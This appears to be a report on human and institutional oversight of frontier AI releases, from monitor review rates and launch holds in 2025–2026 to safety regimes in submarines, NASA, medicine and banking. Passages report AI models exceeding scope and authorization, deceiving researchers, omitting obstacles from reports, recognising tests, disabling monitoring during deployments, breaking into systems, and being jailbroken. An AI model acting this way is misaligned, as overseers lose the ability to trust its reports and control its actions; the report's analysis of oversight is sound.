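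People then become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that figure held for a whole project, making Claude infinitely fast would make the project only 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8), while eliminating the wait would make it five times as fast (1/0.2). A company in a race therefore has a strong reason to remove the human reviewer, and this reason grows stronger as the model gets faster.

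Review is already mostly automated. The percentages in the Apollo report are striking, but the companies did not publish all of them.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 session records a week, or one to two in every thousand | Anthropic's own figures, for its most-used internal platform |
| People at Anthropic review about 50 records a week | Anthropic's own figure |
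| Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week | Inferred by Pistillo and colleagues from the flagging rate |
| People review 0.00005% to 0.0001% of them | Inferred by Pistillo and colleagues |
| OpenAI escalates 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review | Inferred by Pistillo and colleagues from OpenAI's reporting |
| Alert within 15 minutes, human review three minutes later, run stopped after another two and a half hours | OpenAI's own figures |

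If Anthropic's 100,000 flags represent one in every thousand records, there are 100 million records. If they represent two in every thousand, there are 50 million. Fifty human reviews therefore cover between one record in a million and one in two million. This figure counts only dedicated safety reviews, so it excludes the reviewing that employees do when they read an agent's code before using it.

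A low share is not necessarily dangerous either. Fifty reviews a week might be plenty if the automated monitors passed every serious case to a person. If they missed half of them, reviewing a thousand times as many of the flagged records would not help, because the missed cases would not be among them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has tested the two companies' automated monitors this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

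### Does approval without checking count as a decision?

People still make the final choice to train, deploy or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues list chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees among those who decide. Their list is based on the companies' published policies, so it describes formal authority. Real authority may be passing to the agents that prepare the proposals, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict when a boss has little time to investigate.

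In a trial published by Anthropic, people chose the option 86% of the time when their AI agent had secretly been told to favour it. Some might have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't measure the agent's influence. But the participants could at least have questioned the advice. A manager who cannot follow the work has less basis for doing so, particularly if other agents have designed the tests and summarised the results.

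If an executive receives 100 proposals, 10 of them flawed, and approves 90 without being able to tell which are flawed, she will approve about 9 flawed proposals and 81 sound ones. One in ten of the approved proposals is flawed, the same share as in the original 100. Her review has made the approved proposals no safer, although her refusals make her look like an active reviewer.

An executive who signs off on work she cannot check herself is still making a decision, because she accepts a risk for which others can hold her responsible. Executives have always approved work this way. She can also insist on a smaller trial or ask a separate team to repeat the tests. But her signature is not evidence that the work is sound, and a company that counts it as a safety check is relying on the agents to check themselves.

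Relying on human experts is safer in one respect, because managers know something about the experts' motives and can compare several people's views. When one AI agent reviews another, both may miss the same problems. Pistillo and colleagues fear that an agent with the wrong goals could influence its successor's training and sabotage the tests meant to expose the problem, so that each generation passes the fault to a more capable one. They point out that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave.

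Their prediction that the transfer will "soon be complete" is less certain. It rests on the companies' own expectations for 2027 and 2028, and the evidence that agents are taking over decisions is weaker than the evidence about code. In one of their examples, an Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment but people still set the direction. Apollo tests AI systems for developers and might gain work from the outside assessments it recommends, so its figures are worth checking. Readers can trace most of them to the companies.

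Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate to an AI agent. These could include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company and weakening the oversight of agents. Companies would test the people who hold these powers by sending them flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. In a November filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it was considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but did not say which. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents launched deployments with the monitoring disabled. Without a published list, outsiders cannot tell whether those agents made a decision that OpenAI had reserved for people.

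## Who can stop a launch, and when have they done so?

Safety staff, the chief executive, the board, a major partner and the government can each stop the launch of an AI model, or at least make it very hard. In the known cases from 2025 and 2026, either the company's management or the American government held back the launch. There is no public sign that a board ordered any of these holds.

Safety staff have the weakest formal power. At OpenAI they can only recommend, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer shares certain decisions with the chief executive. Their clearest public success came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns "voiced by its researchers", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Management still had to agree. Employees can also resign together, a power that no framework mentions. OpenAI's staff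 threatened to do so in November 2023, though to bring back a chief executive rather than to stop a model.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and the nonprofit's six directors could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote. On Friday 17 November 2023 four of the directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Murati took over as interim chief executive.

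Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, but learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Talks about his return failed over the weekend, and late on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

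By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on and was joined by Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

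WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although his conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or any warning to OpenAI's main partners, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from information. The directors may well have lacked information, but they also could not run OpenAI without its engineers and Microsoft's computers. Once Microsoft had offered the engineers jobs, the directors risked being left in charge of a company without staff. Many employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was planning a share sale that would have valued it at about $86 billion. Others may have trusted Altman, or objected to a decision that nobody had explained to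 them.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a launch than it might seem. A month's delay to a model would matter much less to employees than losing their chief executive, and it is hard to imagine 700 of them resigning over it. The directors might also have prevailed if they had prepared Microsoft for their decision and published their reasons. But a director who now wants to overrule a popular chief executive knows that the chief executive can appeal to the staff and the investors, and that the last three directors who lost such a dispute also lost their seats.

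### The committee that can delay a release

OpenAI gave its board a more specific power in September 2024, when it turned the Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight body. OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair, and Altman, who had been a member, left the committee.

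In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a stronger version of this power as a condition of not opposing OpenAI's restructuring plan. The committee can now halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so it doesn't have to prove that management broke a rule. This power goes well beyond the "visibility into processes" in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework.

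Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever used the power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether it had halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the delays to GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 Astra or its open-weight model, though the committee may have pressed for some of them in private. A veto can also work without being used, if executives fix problems because they expect the committee to object, but outsiders could not distinguish this from a committee that approves everything.

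### What the companies held back

Management made most of the known decisions to hold back a model. The table lists four of them, with the person or company who announced or explained each. None of the announcements described here states who had final authority.

| Date | Model and restriction | Stated reason | Who explained it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model, delayed indefinitely | More safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the model back | Altman | OpenAI's other models stayed on sale. It released this one on 5 August |
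| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, limited to selected companies | Hacking ability too strong for the public | Anthropic | The selected companies used it, and Anthropic released a successor in June |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, strongest hacking features limited to trusted testers | Critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Customers got the rest of the model |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, held back from the public | Exceeding its instructions, and poor reporting of its own work | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

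Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer cannot withdraw it or add a filter later. Altman gave this as his reason for the July 2025 delay of OpenAI's open-weight model, according to the Russian news site Rambler. OpenAI had already postponed the model once. Safety may not have been the only reason, since Aidan Clark, a vice president for research, called the model "phenomenal" but said the team needed more time to perfect it.

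OpenAI used some of the time to train a version of the model for harmful purposes, to see how far an attacker could take it. According to the model card published in August, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the altered version did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. This is a rare public statement of what the group decided. The process fits the framework's procedure well, because OpenAI designed a test for the particular danger of this launch and the reviewers reached a finding before release.

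Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies under Project Glasswing, which gave them time to strengthen their defences before other developers produced similar models. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for broad release. The preview was still a launch, so Anthropic stopped only the general release.

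OpenAI let the government examine GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called this voluntary review a "productive process" in an interview with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. A Muse model had broken into another company's systems that summer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let the model reach the internet during testing by Irregular, an AI security firm.

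### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The company cancelled the release after the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

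Jain gave a narrower explanation, saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping to the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but a model that keeps trying after a failed attempt may also try to get around a restriction its user set on purpose.

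Jain explained the decision but did not claim to have made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated had the authority to decide. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most capable models three days later, but it is unclear whether that included GPT-6.1 Astra. The hold did not cover every 6.1 model, since OpenAI sold a lighter one called GPT-6.1 Sol.

On 17 November, about seven weeks after the hold, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The new model was considerably better at hacking. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó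 su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In response, OpenAI tightened its restrictions on hacking requests, and admitted that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 also recorded that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met when they reported on their work, which sounds much like one of Jain's complaints. OpenAI said it was investigating why. In early tests, the models were also easier to persuade to break their rules, and the company adjusted their refusals.

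GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, even if it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra. Or the decisive fault in September may have been exceeding instructions, which OpenAI could have fixed by November. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault it had rejected in September, when public attention was greater. Results from the same honesty tests on all three models would largely settle this, although GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

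### Amazon's report and the suspension of Fable 5

A partner's formal power over a launch depends on its contracts with the developer. Microsoft once shared a review committee with OpenAI, and after the 2023 crisis it held a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. But in the Indian test of GPT-4, it was Microsoft that launched too early. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, did more than any other partner to stop a model, and its effect came through the government.

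Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Amazon's researchers then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

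After the government learned of the report, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop any foreign national from using either model, including its own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls in this way. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. An order based on location would have been easier to follow. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks and kept the service running elsewhere.

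Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the reasons for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new launches by every leading developer. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

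Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, also reached it. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that he reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models also posed. Officials may have had other evidence that they did not publish.

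If Anthropic and Stamos are right, the suspension was probably a coordination failure. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American government and others. If the officials who signed the order had known what weaker models could do, they might have asked for a repair and left the model available. A source told Axios (*AI+ Government*, 2026) that an agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) might have prevented the order. Anthropic has since proposed such a scale, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google helping to draft it. It would rate jailbreaks by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use, and how easily others could find them.

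It is unclear whether Amazon wanted the suspension, since its own cloud customers also lost Fable 5. Amazon's researchers may have expected the developer to fix a fault in the usual way, without the government withdrawing the model.

Anthropic got Fable 5 back into use by training a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

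Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The promise involves officials before launch but does not give them a veto.

### Did the government decide when GPT-5.6 came out?

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was unavailable. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one source, that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to restrict the model to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to limit a model before its release. Altman had spoken the day before to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had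 tested and approved the model.

OpenAI confirmed the next day, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had shown officials its plans and was starting with a small group of partners "at their request". It objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". It also gave its own reason for launching in stages. Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the Critical threshold for hacking, but no set of tests could cover every way people might use it. OpenAI could have launched in stages for this reason alone, but Altman had told employees that the arrangement was not the company's "preferred long term model", which suggests that the government's request was decisive.

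The accounts also differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which customers were taking part, while the Los Angeles Times reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". His complaint suggests that officials did more than receive a list.

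CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later.

The White House rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted", an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had set up voluntary testing of models for up to 30 days before release and barred mandatory licensing. But a week before the denial, Lutnick posted that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to NDTV Profit's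 *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic was under a legal order, so Lutnick did have something to approve in its case. OpenAI had received only a request, so the White House was formally right that the decision belonged to the company. But OpenAI had watched a competitor lose its newest models two weeks earlier, and its executives would have found a request from the same government very hard to refuse. Officials therefore seem to have had considerable real authority over when GPT-5.6 came out, although they had no formal authority. Axios' source gave a milder account, in which OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic.

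Nobody outside the talks knows what would have counted as passing the government's review. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on how little the government disclosed about the way it evaluates and clears models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the administration itself did not know what it required, and predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. The prediction was wrong, as both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general release by 9 July, before the 1 August deadline for the new framework. But the complaint about the missing standard was fair. Without one, companies can't tell what to fix before they ask for clearance, and it is impossible to judge later whether officials were strict or lenient.

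CAISI also has little money for the work. Axios reported that it had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the agency needed $84 million a year for the tasks in Trump's AI plan. The Institute for Security and Technology found a weakness in a proposed framework that would make testing by CAISI compulsory. The agency could not block a launch, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. A small agency that needed six weeks to test a model properly would often miss a 30-day deadline.

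The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer formal power to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with enforcement beginning in August 2026. Even while protesting against the order in June, Anthropic said the US government should also be able to block unsafe launches, through a transparent process set out in law.

### Does internal review work, or do companies respond to pressure?

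The 2026 holds may show that companies' reviews have begun to work. When OpenAI explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, it named particular faults found in testing, and its researchers had raised the concerns. Another possibility is that executives hold models after public incidents, when customers, journalists and politicians are watching. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision fits this explanation too, since OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that its agents had entered government websites, and it was among the companies due at the White House the next day.

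In the two earliest cases, the order of events suggests that internal review, rather than outside pressure, led the companies to hold back. No public incident forced OpenAI to delay its open-weight model in July 2025, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April 2026, before that summer's break-ins. Pressure on Anthropic came afterwards, and the company's own warning helped bring it about. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and told officials he had built "a cyber weapon", which got "everyone really worried".

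Incidents were so common that the timing of the later holds is weaker evidence than it seems that incidents prompted them. KTVU lists disclosures on 21 July, 30 July, 5 August and 18 September that AI systems had hacked other organisations. Of the 70 days from 21 July to 28 September, 41 fall within two weeks after one of these disclosures, so a hold on a randomly chosen day would have had a 59% chance of following one that closely. OpenAI also needed to decide on GPT-6.1 Astra by about the end of September because it had planned to launch in October.

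The published holds may also be unrepresentative of all holds. The Wall Street Journal reported the GPT-6.1 decision before OpenAI issued a statement. Without that article, the public might have learned of the decision much later or not at all. Companies may have quietly dropped other models in calmer years. If so, closer attention from journalists explains part of the apparent increase in 2026.

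On balance, the evidence suggests that the objections came from internal tests and that outside pressure made executives more willing to act on them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o supports this, since managers launched it despite testers' unease, before any of these incidents. By September 2026 the company had written new rules on behaviour, but it also faced pressure over a public break-in, and there is no good way to separate the effects of the two.

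On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News also reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but Mathur and KTVU describe only a delay in training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is "not satisfied" with progress by January. He also proposed that regulators should be able to block releases, training and internal deployment. Such a law would also bind his competitors, so the announcement served a political purpose as well as a technical one.

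None of the holds that management chose took a company's main product off the market. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 25 days when OpenAI held back its successor, and Anthropic was still selling Fable and other Claude models when it delayed its next one. Only Anthropic lost its newest model after launch, under a government order in June. A hold would be much stronger evidence of effective internal review if a competitor had just launched a better model than the company's own and nobody outside the company knew that its reviewers had objected.

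## How do other organisations give someone the duty and the power to say no?

They require a particular person's approval before work can go ahead, and they put in writing what that person must judge. Some also prevent the managers who want to go ahead from controlling that person's budget and promotion. The US Navy's submarine safety programme has the clearest record of success among the examples below. Medicine makers, banks, aircraft carriers and NASA use some of the same methods, with results that are harder to measure.

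### Three offices that can keep a submarine in port

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy thinks a pipe joint failed, seawater flooded the engine room and shorted the electrics, and the reactor shut down, according to the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* to Congress (Sullivan, 2003). Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard. If the rest were no better, the submarine sailed with more than 400 substandard joints.

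The Navy created its SUBSAFE programme less than two months later. SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE's reviewers do not have to consider whether the submarine can carry out its mission.

A programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, collects the evidence that a submarine is safe and presents it to a senior certifying official. Representatives of two other offices must be present and agree: the technical authority, which sets the engineering standards and approves exceptions to them, and the safety and quality office, which audits the work. Each of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The first certificate allows only sea trials, and the submarine needs another review before it can operate without restrictions.

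SUBSAFE accepts only what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed weld records and pressure-test results. If any of this evidence is missing, the submarine gets no certificate and stays in port, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". At Morton Thiokol in 1986, by contrast, missing data about cold O-rings counted in favour of launching.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has since lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had no SUBSAFE certificate. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, when the rate was about one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy could have expected six or seven losses in the 40 years before Sullivan testified, and the chance of having no more than one by luck was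 about 1%. SUBSAFE probably explains much of the improvement, since it addressed the faults that investigators found after Thresher, but submarine design and the size of the fleet also changed. Sullivan also said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have saved Scorpion, but that is hard to know if the cause of her sinking is unknown, as NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, says it is.

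The programme deteriorated in the 1980s after two decades of success. A review found that staff had become complacent and were beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy discovered this through its own audits and a series of component failures, before it lost a submarine. It now holds annual training where staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

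The reviewers are also less independent than one would expect from three separate offices. The safety office, set up in 1985, belongs to the Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certifies submarines after major maintenance. Someone who objects could therefore work under an official who wants the submarine back at sea. This danger is reduced because a different directorate makes the final decision on technical requirements, and a committee of admirals from several parts of the command oversees the programme.

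### NASA's technical authority

According to NAVSEA, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia named SUBSAFE as one of three successful safety programmes that could serve as models for NASA. NASA already knew about SUBSAFE, because it had begun comparing methods with the Navy in August 2002. Forty Navy staff were spending a week at the Kennedy Space Center when Columbia launched from there on 16 January 2003.

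The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and not responsible for schedule or cost. The authority would control the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. These powers would have mattered before Challenger, when the booster manager waived his own launch constraint six times and his project decided that O-ring damage was not an anomaly.

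NASA's use of waivers was far from the Navy's practice. SUBSAFE treats an exception to its standards as unusual. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, compared with a little over 4,000 parts in its most critical categories. A new authority that inherited thousands of waivers could not have examined each one closely without grounding the fleet.

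NASA now divides this authority among engineering, safety and medical specialists outside each programme's chain of command. The programme manager still accepts the residual risk, but the relevant specialists must formally agree that it is acceptable. If lives are at stake, the people taking the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent. NASA thus separates three decisions that OpenAI's framework gives to one person. The arrangement has not always worked. In 2024, NASA let Starliner carry a crew without settling whether its thrusters could withstand the heat.

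### A certificate for every batch of medicine

In the European Union, a specialist known as a Qualified Person must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer or importer can sell or export it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out the procedure. Until a batch is certified, it must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site. The company also needs safeguards, such as separate storage and labels, to keep uncertified batches out of its saleable stock.

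The Qualified Person must personally make sure that the company's manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national rules, and that a register records the decision. Another 21 checks can go to trained staff or outside firms. These include whether the test results meet the specification, whether someone has audited every factory involved, and whether any investigation into the batch has gone far enough. The Qualified Person must still make sure that these checks happen, and needs continuing evidence that the company's quality system is reliable.

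If something unexpected goes wrong during production, the Qualified Person may still certify the batch, but only if it meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment shows a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy. Annex 16 does not list a shortage or a sales deadline among the reasons for certifying. When several factories contribute to one batch, their Qualified Persons can share responsibility only through a written agreement, which must also specify who assesses deviations.

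Annex 16 makes one identifiable person, the Qualified Person, responsible for each batch. It sets no penalties, although people often describe the Qualified Person as personally liable. The company that holds the marketing licence has ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety over its lifetime. The Qualified Person works for the manufacturer or importer, so their independence depends more on professional duty than on having a separate employer.

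The evidence for this arrangement is weaker than for SUBSAFE because there is no comparable count of disasters before and after it began. The arrangement can also miss a danger in batch after batch if the licensed tests don't look for it, because a Qualified Person certifies that a batch matches its licence. In 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, because they contained a probable carcinogen that the routine tests were not designed to find.

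### A map of who answers for what in a bank

A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and other financial firms. Each senior manager must have a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm must keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. Firms must assign some responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, to a named person. If that person's part of the business breaks the rules, regulators can ask whether they took reasonable steps to prevent it.

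Regulators must also approve the managers before they take up their posts. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that the authority, which supervises banks and insurers, had never formally rejected a candidate. But in the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications and withdrew 98, and some of the withdrawals may have been to avoid a refusal. A regulator can therefore influence appointments without recording a refusal.

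In the authority's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms the authority regulates. A bigger problem is that firms were answering their own regulator, which the authority itself gave as a reason for caution. In a separate and more convincing survey of bank employees, the share who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That rise may have had other causes, and a third of employees still did not agree.

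Disciplinary records suggest a smaller effect. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 such reports in about four and a half years, or about one a year for every 2,200 of the roughly 7,850 senior posts, which it called modest.

Few cases have ended in a penalty. By mid-2024, British regulators had successfully concluded only three cases against senior managers for breaking the regime's conduct rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*.

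| Person | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| James Staley, chief executive of Barclays | £642,430 | Tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter to the bank |
| Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB | £81,620 | Breached a conduct rule in connection with the bank's troubled move to a new computer system in 2018 |
| Former chief executive of Wyelands Bank | £118,808 | Failed to take reasonable steps to control the business |

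The details come from Brearley, in *Barclays boss fined more than £640,000 in whistleblowing case*, and from the law firms Linklaters and A&O Shearman. Abarca's case is the closest to a launch decision. Regulators fined TSB £48.5 million over the same failure, nearly 600 times as much as they fined him. The Wyelands case shows how a map can fail. At various times the chief executive also did some or all of the work of the chief risk officer and the chief finance officer, so he was responsible for checking his own work.

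The small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find it hard to prove that someone didn't take reasonable steps. Figures from an earlier freedom-of-information request support the second explanation a little. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how firms treat customers and markets, had opened 64 investigations and taken one enforcement action, although more than half of the investigations were still open. The Prudential Regulation Authority says it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision, by asking which manager is responsible for fixing a problem. The government and both regulators now want to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

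The regime gives a bank manager a personal reason to object to a new product, because she may have to answer for the result. But it doesn't require anyone to approve the product before the bank launches it, so the launch goes ahead if she stays silent.

### Junior crew who can stop the flight deck

On American aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has, in the right circumstances, "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flying at once without asking a superior. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes this practice, based on long periods of observation aboard two carriers. Officers may later review or criticise the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. The carriers work this way because danger on deck can develop faster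 than a message can travel up the chain of command.

This authority is only one of several safeguards. Before each landing, separate teams set four engines that control the cables used to catch the aircraft. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen for a mistake as the settings come over the radio. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew estimated six or seven serious errors across the fleet in 20 years.

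The figures are better evidence about the repeated checks than about the right to halt flying, because the researchers did not count how often sailors used that right. The Navy's longer record is also hard to interpret. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, but those totals cover all naval aircraft and are not adjusted for how much they flew. Carriers also gained angled decks, better landing lights and radar control after the Second World War, which may explain part of the fall.

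The same article shows that stopping is much harder for the ship as a whole. Rochlin and colleagues watched one carrier lose two weeks of preparation to save money. It had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the danger to people and equipment visibly increased. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready. A captain who declares the ship unready may also delay a deployment, a much bigger disruption than the few minutes that may be lost when a sailor waves off a landing.

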